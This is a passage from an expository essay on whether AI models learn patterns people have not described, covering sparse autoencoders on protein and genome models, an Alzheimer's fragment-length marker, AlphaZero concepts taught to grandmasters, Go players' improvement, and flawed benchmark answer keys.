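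That figure holds only if real regularities are as easy to detect as planted ones, and they may well be harder. GPT-3.5 already had a lot of information about Paris before City 50337 appeared in its training data, so it only had to attach a new label to a familiar place. Its success with *x* + 883 shows that a model can learn an unfamiliar rule, but this one used a familiar operation, addition. An unstated regularity in biology might not match any concept a model has learned from text, and whatever AlphaFold uses to judge a protein's shape may be far too complicated to write as a short formula.

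The label is also a hint, because "City 50337" implies that there is one thing to identify. The instructions in the city experiment also stated that the numbers stood for real cities. Treutlein's team removed this kind of help in another task, which is the closest of their tasks to a real unstated regularity. Each example contained three inputs and outputs from one of two functions, with no names and no sign that there were two. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but when the team asked it to pick out the functions from a list, it did poorly, though better than the baseline.

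Researchers who look only for the rule they planted can overlook other true regularities that the model has learned from the same data. For example, a network that represented elliptical orbits but not forces would fail a test for Newton's law, even though the ellipse would have been a major discovery in 1600, before Kepler published his laws.

A stricter experiment would use two teams. One would plant a rule and train a model on data that obey it. The other would receive the model and the data, but not the rule or any hint of its form, and would have to state what the model had learned. Some of the data sets should contain no planted rule, so that the second team could not assume there was something to find. The experiment would also need a control group with the same data but no model, because skilled analysts might find the rule from the data alone.

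## Unnamed patterns found inside protein and genome models

A probe can find a pattern inside a network only if the investigator already knows what to look for. Researchers who study protein and genome models have tried to avoid this limit with sparse autoencoders, which sort a network's internal numbers into candidate patterns without using labels. Biology suits this approach because researchers can check many candidates against large databases of known patterns and then examine those that match nothing.

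### Training on sequences alone

A *protein language model* learns from amino acid sequences much as an ordinary language model learns from text. *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* describes the usual method, which hides amino acids at random and has the model predict them. For each hidden position, the model gives a probability to each of the 20 kinds of amino acid, and the penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the right one. The penalty is 3.0 if the model gives all 20 the same probability, and 0.69 if it gives the right one a probability of one half.

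The sequences come with no information about what the proteins do. But a site that binds a metal atom, for example, needs particular amino acids in particular places, so a model that recognises the site from its surroundings can better predict the hidden amino acids. Such models also learn enough about protein shape that researchers use them in programs that predict protein structures.

A *genome language model* does the same with the four letters of DNA. The best-known is Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, which predicts the next letter from those before it. Brixi and colleagues (2026) report in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they trained it on 9 trillion letters from every domain of life. It can take in a million letters at a time and, without further training, predicts which mutations are harmful.

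### From probes to sparse autoencoders

To build a probe for binding sites, a researcher runs proteins through the model and records the numbers it computes at each amino acid. A database labels each amino acid "binding site" or "not". The researcher fits weights so that the weighted sum of the numbers is high at binding sites and low elsewhere, then tests the weights on other proteins, which must also be labeled.

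A *sparse autoencoder* needs only the internal numbers. It relies on the hypothesis of *superposition*, which holds that a network can represent more patterns than it has numbers, provided that only a few patterns are present at once. Each pattern is then a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions among the numbers. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns an internal representation *x* into a much longer list of activations *z*, most of them zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild *x* by adding up the directions of the active features:

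x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, zᵢ is how strongly it is active and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts both halves to minimise a loss, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give in its standard form as the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a charge for activity, and λ sets the rate.

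For an invented example, suppose that *x* is (1.2, 1.6), *b* is zero and λ is 0.1. The autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8):

| Active features | Squared error | Charge | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| First at 1.2, second at 1.6 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Third at 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The last two options both rebuild *x* exactly, but using the third feature alone incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. If the network represents one pattern in that direction, the autoencoder has found it. But if the first two directions are the real patterns and they usually occur together in these proportions, training will still favor the third, which is then only a mixture of the two. We therefore can't tell from a low loss which case holds.

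The autoencoder's features have numbers instead of names, so a researcher has to work out what each one responds to by looking at where it is active.

### InterPLM and the missing labels

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) applied this method to a small, 8-million-parameter version of ESM-2, a widely used protein language model. Each of the model's six layers produces 320 numbers for every amino acid, and the autoencoders expanded these into 10,240 features per layer.

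To find out what the features responded to, Simon and Zou used Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators mark known sites and regions in proteins. They took 50,000 proteins and 433 kinds of annotation, and compared where each feature was active with where the curators had placed each label. They scored every match with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

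Precision is the share of the feature's active amino acids that carry the label. Recall is normally the share of labelled amino acids on which the feature is active, but this gives a misleadingly low score to a feature that marks only the key positions in a long region. One feature was active on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but its ordinary recall was 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore counted the share of labelled regions in which a feature was active at least once, which gave this feature a recall of 1.

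A match counted if its F1 was above 0.5. This is a fairly low bar, since a feature that is active in every labelled region reaches 0.5 even if two thirds of its active amino acids lie outside those regions. With more than four million pairs of features and annotations to compare, some would also match by luck, so Simon and Zou required a match to pass on each of two halves of the protein set. But they divided the set at random, so close relatives could be in both halves, which makes the second test easier to pass.

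Up to 2,548 of the 10,240 features in a layer passed, covering up to 143 kinds of annotation. When Simon and Zou tested the 320 original numbers in the same way, at most 46 passed, covering 15 kinds. The gap is smaller as a proportion, about 25% compared with about 14%. Much of the autoencoder's advantage comes from having 32 times as many units, so separate features can represent things that the original numbers combine.

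Some apparent errors turned out to be missing labels in the Swiss-Prot database. One feature marks a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short sequence pattern involved in binding metal. All but one of the proteins on which it was strongly active had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou looked up the exception in another database, InterPro, which listed a Nudix motif. InterPro also confirmed a peptidase S1 domain, part of a family of protein-cutting enzymes, in a protein that Swiss-Prot had not labelled. InterPro showed that each pattern was somewhere in the protein, but not that it was where the feature was active. In a third case, a feature suggested where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Those sites had no annotations to check, and Simon and Zou say that confirming them would take further work.

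The first two cases show that a feature can be used to correct a database, but not that the model had learned something biologists didn't know. People had already described the Nudix box and peptidase S1, and another database had already recorded them in these proteins. The bacterial binding sites are somewhat stronger evidence because nobody may have located them in those proteins before, but biologists already knew this type of site, and one related protein already had labels for it.

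A new pattern would be one that recurs across proteins and that nobody has described. Fewer than 20% of the features matched a Swiss-Prot annotation, but the rest are not necessarily new, because a database can lack a whole category that biologists know well. One unmatched feature responded to the hexapeptide beta helix, a coiled shape in which a six-amino-acid pattern repeats. Biologists had already named this shape, but Swiss-Prot has no annotation for it. Catalogues of short motifs are especially incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, which introduces another autoencoder for finding motifs without labels, notes that the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database had only about 350 curated motifs in 2025. An unmatched feature is therefore a reason to start searching the literature. Some unmatched features will be mixtures like the one in the invented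 example.

### Features in Evo 2

The Arc Institute worked with Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, to train autoencoders on Evo 2. Goodfire used the output of layer 26 and a design called BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active across a batch of examples instead of charging for activity. Brixi and colleagues report features for four kinds of structure:

| Feature responds to | What it is |
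|---|---|
| Exon–intron boundaries | Where the parts of a gene that cells keep in the final RNA meet the parts they cut out |
| Transcription factor binding sites | Short stretches of DNA where proteins attach to turn genes up or down |
| Protein structural elements | DNA that codes for particular local shapes in a protein |
| Prophage regions | Viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome |

The third kind is notable because Evo 2 learned from DNA letters alone, which say nothing directly about the shape of a protein.

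In each case, researchers checked the features against what biologists already knew. Goodfire compared features with standard biological concepts on a large scale. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays features on 100 bacterial genomes, ranked by how accurately they pick out known concepts, and many have very high F1 scores. A separate study of human DNA, *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features were easier to interpret than Evo 2's original internal numbers in 42 of 55 evaluations.

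The Evo 2 researchers often started with a concept and looked for a feature that responded to it. This avoids guessing what thousands of features mean, but it finds features only for concepts someone has thought to look for. A prophage feature may well lead biologists to viral DNA that nobody had noticed in a particular genome, but as with the Nudix box, the pattern itself would already be known.

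### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire makes a stronger claim about a different model, calling a marker for Alzheimer's disease "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

The company Prima Mente built Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on human DNA sequences that also record *methylation*, small chemical tags on the DNA that help control which genes are active. Some of this DNA was *cell-free DNA*, short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's from these fragments. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* reports high accuracy for both Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

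Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the company then looked for the signal the classifier was using. Probes could accurately predict both methylation and fragment length from Pleiades' last layer. Probes cannot show which of these the classifier relied on, so Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used *gradient attribution*, which estimates each feature's contribution to an output from how the output responds to small changes in that feature. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine correlated strongly with fragment length, though the researchers had expected methylation to matter most.

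The researchers tested the idea without Pleiades by fitting a logistic regression to measurements of fragment length. The training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had Alzheimer's, and the patients and controls were well matched for age and sex. Seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome gave 2,478 candidate measurements. The researchers resampled the 81 people 100 times and kept the 11 measurements selected in at least 90 of the samples.

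Resampling guards against a measurement that depends on one or two unusual people. It does not guard against a difference that arose by chance in the 81 people as a group, because such a difference will appear in nearly every resample. With 30 times as many measurements as people, there are likely to be some. The important test was therefore on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, who differed in age, in how doctors had diagnosed them and possibly in how laboratories had handled their blood:

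| Measurements used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Which cells the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, which is some evidence of a signal. But it runs from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect, and it overlaps heavily with the intervals for the other two. A group of 25 is too small to show that fragment length is a better marker than the others. The researchers also tried at least six combinations of measurements on the same 25 people, which inflates the best score a little.

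Goodfire acknowledges the wide intervals and says validation in larger groups is under way. The OPTIMA test used new patients but the same researchers and analysis, so it is not an independent replication.

The researchers also say that the link between fragment length and Alzheimer's might be an artefact of how the data were collected. For example, blood cells that burst while a sample waits in a laboratory release long pieces of DNA. If the patients' samples tended to wait longer than the controls', fragment length would predict who had Alzheimer's without reflecting the disease. Matching people for age and sex does not prevent this. The classifier failed on data from people with Parkinson's (AUC 0.51), which Goodfire takes as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But it could also have failed because it does not work on data from other laboratories. A better test of specificity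 would include Alzheimer's and Parkinson's patients whose blood the same clinic collected in the same way.

Much of the background was already published. Biologists knew that DNA in cells winds around protein spools and that cell-free fragments are often 167 letters long, the length wound around one spool plus a linking piece. Cancer researchers had used fragment lengths to detect tumours since at least 2019. Goodfire found no systematic use of fragment lengths for Alzheimer's, so the link to this disease was new. As with the co-scientist's hypothesis about borrowed tails, someone who knew the earlier research might have proposed this link. The choice of measurements drew on the cancer research as well as on Pleiades.

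In the body of the report, Goodfire describes its contribution only as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first. To measure how much the model helped, the researchers could give specialists in cell-free DNA the data from the same 81 patients and a list of possible markers, without the results from Pleiades, and ask them which markers to test. If most chose fragment length, looking inside the model would have added little.

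### Features from random networks

An autoencoder will find features in almost any set of numbers, so researchers need to know what it finds in a network that has learned nothing. Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each part of ESM-2, which destroys whatever the model has learned, and repeated the procedure. No feature matched any of the biological annotations, though hundreds responded to a particular kind of amino acid. The thousands of matches in the trained model must therefore depend on its training.

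Language models have not passed this kind of test as clearly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies. A second language model described each feature, then used the description to predict which words would activate it. For the larger models, the descriptions predicted activation about as well in the randomised copies as in the trained models.

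However, features from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, even in the later layers, while features from trained networks became less tied to particular words from layer to layer. This may explain why the protein study got a clearer result. A feature that responds only to the word "Paris" is easy to describe and looks meaningful, but one that responds only to the amino acid glycine matches none of the more complex annotations in Swiss-Prot. ESM-2's small size may also have helped, since Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random networks in their smaller models.

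Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and could move only a limited distance during training. The randomised versions scored 0.87 on a test of how well descriptions fit the features, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. They conclude that the usual scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

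But the limit on movement was fairly loose. A direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with another direction the autoencoder has learned. Two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 in this model, which uses 2,304 numbers per word. These "random" features could therefore contain a lot of learned information, which makes their good scores weaker evidence against autoencoders than good scores from truly random features would be.

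Their experiment with planted features is harder to dismiss. They made artificial representations, each 100 numbers long, by adding together about 20 features from a known set of 3,200, some common and some rare. They then tested whether four types of autoencoder could recover the set. All four accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them, including the BatchTopK design used for both Evo 2 and Pleiades, recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all common ones.

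Real representations may be easier to separate than these artificial ones. Still, an unstated regularity is probably rare, since people tend to notice common patterns first. If autoencoders miss rare features, they will do best on the patterns biologists are most likely to have named already.

Some researchers now doubt that autoencoders are necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that the evidence for superposition was misread and that about 90% of the neurons in a modern language model have one main job. The figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons could detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. InterPLM's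 low score for the original numbers does not show that autoencoders are necessary, because those numbers were the totals that each layer passes on. Shone and Dunlap studied neurons inside the layers, which add to those totals.

### Names that fit too easily

A person or a language model asked to describe a feature will usually come up with some description. If the feature responds to a new pattern that occurs mainly in one family of enzymes, the easiest description is the name of the family, which leaves the new pattern unrecorded.

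Simon and Zou had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features. For each feature, they gave Claude about 40 proteins, with their database entries and the amino acids on which the feature was active. Claude then used its description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other proteins. The median correlation with the actual responses was 0.72, so most of the descriptions were informative.

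But this test scored only the feature's strongest response in each protein, not where it occurred, so a description that named only the enzyme family could do well. Claude also had database entries for the test proteins, which often state the family. A stricter test would withhold those entries and ask which amino acids activate the feature, including some proteins from the same family that don't activate it. A description that gave only the family name would then fail, showing that the feature still needed an explanation.

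Human experts can look more closely, but they are slow. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a study of small antibody fragments called nanobodies, notes that interpreting a feature still relies heavily on manual analysis by experts. Even a small model can have 10,240 features in each layer, so experts can examine only some of them, and they may well pick those that already look familiar.

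### Changing a feature to see what happens

A feature can match a biological pattern perfectly even if the model never uses it. The review *From conservation scores to language models* makes this point about attention, the part of a transformer that relates positions to one another. Attention in a protein model often links amino acids that touch in the folded protein, but this does not prove that the model's predictions depend on structure.

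Simon and Zou changed some features' activations and observed the output. They chose a pattern from collagen-like proteins, in which every third amino acid is glycine. They gave the model a short sequence with one glycine and hid the amino acid three places later. Then, only at the visible glycine, they increased the activation of a feature that normally responds to the repeating pattern. The model gave a higher probability to glycine at the hidden position too. Features that respond to glycine in general had no such effect on the hidden position. The model can therefore use the repeating-pattern feature to continue the pattern.

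This example was deliberately simple because it is hard to specify what the output should be for more complex patterns. Raising a feature also shows only how it can affect the output. To test whether the model normally depends on the feature, researchers could switch it off while the model processes natural proteins and check whether predictions get worse only where the pattern occurs.

Even a successful intervention does not prove that an autoencoder has separated the patterns correctly. In the study by Korznikov and colleagues, the partly random autoencoders did as well as ordinary ones at making targeted changes to a model's output (0.73 against 0.72). A mixture of two patterns can change an output in the expected way if one of them is responsible.

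A simple test of Pleiades needs no autoencoder. Researchers could trim a few letters without methylation tags from each end of the recorded DNA fragments and see whether the classifier's diagnoses change. If the classifier relies on fragment length as much as the nine features suggest, the diagnoses should change a lot. Altering the tags without changing the lengths should have less effect.

These difficulties also arise outside biology. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had helped develop sparse autoencoders for language models, announced a change of direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have proven difficult to produce, and the team now focuses on work likely to help with AI safety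 within about 18 months.

Biologists don't need a complete account of a model, because a single feature is enough if it leads to a pattern they can test in the laboratory. The nanobody study came close to this. Its features for heat resistance picked out amino acids already known to stabilise nanobodies, along with others that nobody had characterised. Researchers could replace each uncharacterised amino acid and measure the temperature at which the nanobody unfolds, then do the same for amino acids chosen at random from similar positions. If replacing the uncharacterised amino acids lowered the temperature much more than replacing the random ones, the features would have identified new amino acids that help stabilise nanobodies.

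## Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford tried teaching unfamiliar patterns from AlphaZero to some of the world's best chess players. If players cannot find a program's moves at first, but begin to find such moves in new positions after studying a few examples, they have probably learned something from it, even if nobody can put it into words.

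The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a similar standard, which he called ultra-strong machine learning. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) defines it to mean that people given a machine's explanations must perform measurably better on new examples than people who study by themselves.

### Chess from the rules alone

The program in the experiment was DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its neural network takes a chess position and gives a probability *p* to each move, along with an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search then uses these numbers to explore promising lines of play. AlphaZero began with a random network and played against itself, and training adjusted the network to reduce

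(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ,

plus a small charge for large parameters. Here *z* is the actual result of the game and πₐ is the share of the search that went to move *a*. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second trains the network to favour immediately the moves that it had previously found only by searching.

AlphaZero's training uses no human games, so its knowledge need not match anything players have written. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, it won 28 games and drew 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it relied much more on its network's evaluations of positions and moves.

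Much of AlphaZero's chess judgement was already familiar to human players. It rediscovered the 12 most popular human openings, and *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could detect many human chess concepts in its network. The difficulty is to separate this familiar knowledge from anything players do not already know.

### Comparing chosen and rejected lines

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that explain AlphaZero's plans. They assumed, as work on sparse autoencoders does, that each concept is a direction in the network's internal representation. They found these directions by comparing the lines of play AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected.

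At each step *t*, the network computes a list of numbers zₜ⁺ for the position in the chosen line and zₜ⁻ for the one in the rejected line. The researchers looked for a concept vector *v* that solves this problem:

minimise Σ |vᵢ|, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step.

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The concept must therefore be at least as strong throughout the chosen line as in the rejected one, and the vector should use as few of the network's numbers as possible. A vector of zeros would technically satisfy the condition, so this invented example requires a gap of at least 1:

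| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 3.0, 0.0) | (0.5, 1.0, 1.0) | (0.5, 2.0, −1.0) |
| 2 | (0.0, 2.5, 2.0) | (1.0, 0.5, 1.0) | (−1.0, 2.0, 1.0) |

The best vector is (0, 0.5, 0), which gives a gap of 1 at both steps. The other two numbers are each higher in the chosen line at one step and lower at the other, so neither can distinguish the chosen line at both steps on its own.

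A real layer can have 16,384 numbers, while a line can have only a few moves, so many vectors could satisfy the inequality by chance. To narrow the choice, the researchers added rejected lines that branch off later. They also reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, and ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero valued about equally.

They also chose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero picked different moves, because these were likely to involve advanced knowledge. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker.

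### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Many of the vectors applied to only one position or represented ideas players already had. To find the useful ones, Schut's team collected *prototypes* of each concept, which are other positions where the same vector separates the chosen line from a rejected one. The team trained a student network on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

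For comparison, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and they improved much less. However, the students that trained on a concept's prototypes also did better on random positions, so the prototypes may have been good general training material as well as examples of one idea.

The novelty filter tests whether a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. For each set of games, the team calculated the main directions in which the network's internal numbers vary. It then rebuilt the concept vector as closely as possible from *k* directions of each set:

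novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖².

The *h* directions come from grandmasters' games, the *a* directions come from AlphaZero's, and β and γ are the best-fitting weights. For example, if *v* is (1, 2), the human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1), then the error is 4 for the human direction and 1 for AlphaZero's, so the novelty score is 3. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* tested. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

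A positive score is weaker evidence of novelty than it may seem. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, which could make them fit those games slightly better. Human games also record only what people played, and a grandmaster may know an idea but avoid it because they consider it unsound. Scoring vectors for well-known human concepts in the same way would show how often the filter mislabels known concepts as new.

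### The grandmaster study

The team recruited four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. The team divided the puzzles between the first and last stages at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. A puzzle counted as solved if the player's answer matched AlphaZero's.

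| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published paper gives the fourth change as 6 points, which would be right for a score of seven puzzles out of 16. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives a final score of 44%, which also fits 16 puzzles.

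In one of the first-stage puzzles, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead, which invites Black to chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3 anyway, but the pawn's advance has weakened the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six, and continues developing the other pieces. White stands better in the resulting position, but would be losing if Black's pawn were still on h7.

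Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. Schut's team believes the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines such ideas, but says it is unclear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. Still, the grandmaster who studied them improved from none of four correct to two of four.

### Chance, practice and the answer key

Together, the four players solved 25% of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 47% afterwards. Almost half of the gain came from the first player, whose five successes all came in the last stage. If studying the lines had made no difference, the random division of puzzles would have produced that pattern only about 2% of the time. But the chance that at least one of four players would have a result this unusual is higher.

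Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.12. That standard error does not fit their other figures. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three, and the smallest standard error consistent with these changes is about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one study in 50. This is moderate evidence of improvement, and the team calls the study only a proof of concept.

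Even if the improvement is real, the players may not have learned the concepts. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player may just look harder for surprising moves. Schut's team accepts this possibility but considers it less likely for top players, who routinely search for ideas that are not obvious. The study had no control group of players to test this, although it did have one for the student networks. A better test would give each grandmaster AlphaZero's lines for two concepts, then test them on those two and on two they had not studied. Scores should rise mainly on the studied concepts if the players learned them, and on all four if they were only looking harder for surprising moves. To meet Michie's standard, the team would also need a group of players who spent the same time on the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines.

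Using AlphaZero's moves as the answer key creates another problem. A grandmaster who finds an equally good move gets no credit, and one who imitates AlphaZero's style gains points without necessarily playing better. The positions were ones where a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero, almost certainly still far stronger than any person, preferred a different move. A different strong program could check whether the grandmasters' final answers were better than their first ones. (Checks for whether a program contradicts itself need no answer key, but they cannot measure what a person has learned.)

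Outsiders cannot rerun the whole study because AlphaZero's code and games are private, though the puzzles are public. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the search for concepts to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero. Using Leela would make it easier for others to repeat the teaching experiment.

### What Go players learned

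Professional Go players have been learning from programs on a much larger scale. AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and players could soon study with similar programs at home. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. To measure quality, they used KataGo, a superhuman program:

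quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%, the quality is 97%. Quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. The study calls the first move that makes a game's sequence unlike any earlier one a novel move. Its estimates give these average qualities, in percentage points relative to familiar moves before superhuman programs:

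| | Familiar moves | Novel moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman programs | 0 | −0.61 |
| After them | +0.60 | +0.50 |

Leaving known sequences used to cost players about 0.6 points, and afterwards it cost them about 0.1.

A trend over time cannot show that the programs caused this, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that comes closer. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The grandmaster study had no such comparison group.

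Memorising the programs' moves does not seem to account for all of the players' improvement. Moves that matched a program like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, did become much more common after 2017, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests copying as the reason. But Shin and colleagues found that quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games are unlike any earlier game by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from KataGo's recommendations, which would have taken the game out of any memorised sequence. When the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, so that copied sequences would no longer count as novel, the rise in novelty hardly changed.

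These results make it unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences, but they do not rule out memorised fragments. A player can learn how a program plays in one corner and use it in many games, which will still look new because the rest of the board differs. KataGo also did the grading, so the scores may partly reflect how far players adopted the style of such programs.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in style that would be hard to memorise move by move. They measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. Since 2016, professionals have tolerated more of this interdependence than their predecessors, and their games look more like those of neural networks. Simple habits, such as how far each move is from the last, do not explain the change. This suggests that players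 have absorbed a general approach as well as individual moves. However, the increase began after 2008, when programs were improving but still much weaker than the best players, so AlphaGo and its successors cannot be the whole cause.

### Explanations in words

The grandmasters learned from examples without explanation. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tested whether language models could describe a good move's advantages in words. They gave a model four positions that followed Stockfish's best move and four that followed a weaker one, and had it propose a pattern found only in the first group. They then tested each pattern on 24 new positions, including some where a good line had later gone wrong, and scored it by its accuracy on the kind of position where it did worst.

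The models did poorly. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3%, and one of its patterns only checked that the two queens stood on particular squares. Press and Golubev then had the models build a collection of patterns that were more common in winning positions than losing ones. Choosing explanations from this collection raised Fable 5's score to 30%. The same method found useful patterns in Go, draughts and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Anthropic's Opus 5 produced one of the more unusual chess patterns, which compares how many of each side's legal moves risk losing the piece that moves.

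Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations in 60% of comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 71%. The players judged the explanations but did not have to learn from them, and people can be poor judges of what will help them. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*'s teaching experiment, machine-written explanations got better ratings than short ones by experts, but only the experts' explanations helped, and they helped only people who had started with higher scores.

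### When teaching works and when it fails

Successful teaching shows two things that a successful prediction does not. The test before teaching shows that the learners either lacked the pattern or did not use it, and their improvement on new cases shows that the pattern is simple enough for people to apply without the machine. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends a similar test for science, in which people taught by an AI system try to solve problems or design experiments that they previously could not. Even then, the learners may have learned a different pattern from the one the machine uses, as may have happened when people practised telling men's retinas from women's.

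Failure is harder to interpret because the fault may lie with the examples, the time allowed or the learner. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai (2020) reports that a machine's theory helped people learn simple two-player games when it was within a "cognitive window", roughly a limit on how complicated a theory people can use. People given a theory outside that window did worse than those who had no help. Some of AlphaZero's knowledge may be too complicated in the same way. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could read human concepts from the early layers of another strong chess network with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50–65%. A move may also be good only for reasons that emerge from a long calculation, and then there may be no general pattern to learn.

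The grandmaster study shows why a person's failure to learn a concept proves little. All 13 concepts had passed the teachability filter, which means a student network had learned something useful from examples of each, yet the grandmasters' scores did not improve on five of them. Some of these failures could be bad luck, since there were only four puzzles per concept at each stage, and the players might have learned the rest of the five with more examples or time.

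## Grading answers that no one can verify

A language model can lose marks for a good answer that is not in the answer key, as grandmasters could when their moves were graded against AlphaZero's. When experts write the key, this is most likely to happen on questions where the model has learned something the experts don't know.

### Faulty answer keys

Some answer keys contain simple mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives an example from a set of arithmetic problems. Jake brings six balloons to a park and buys three more there. The question is how many he brought. The key's answer is 9, but the right answer is 6.

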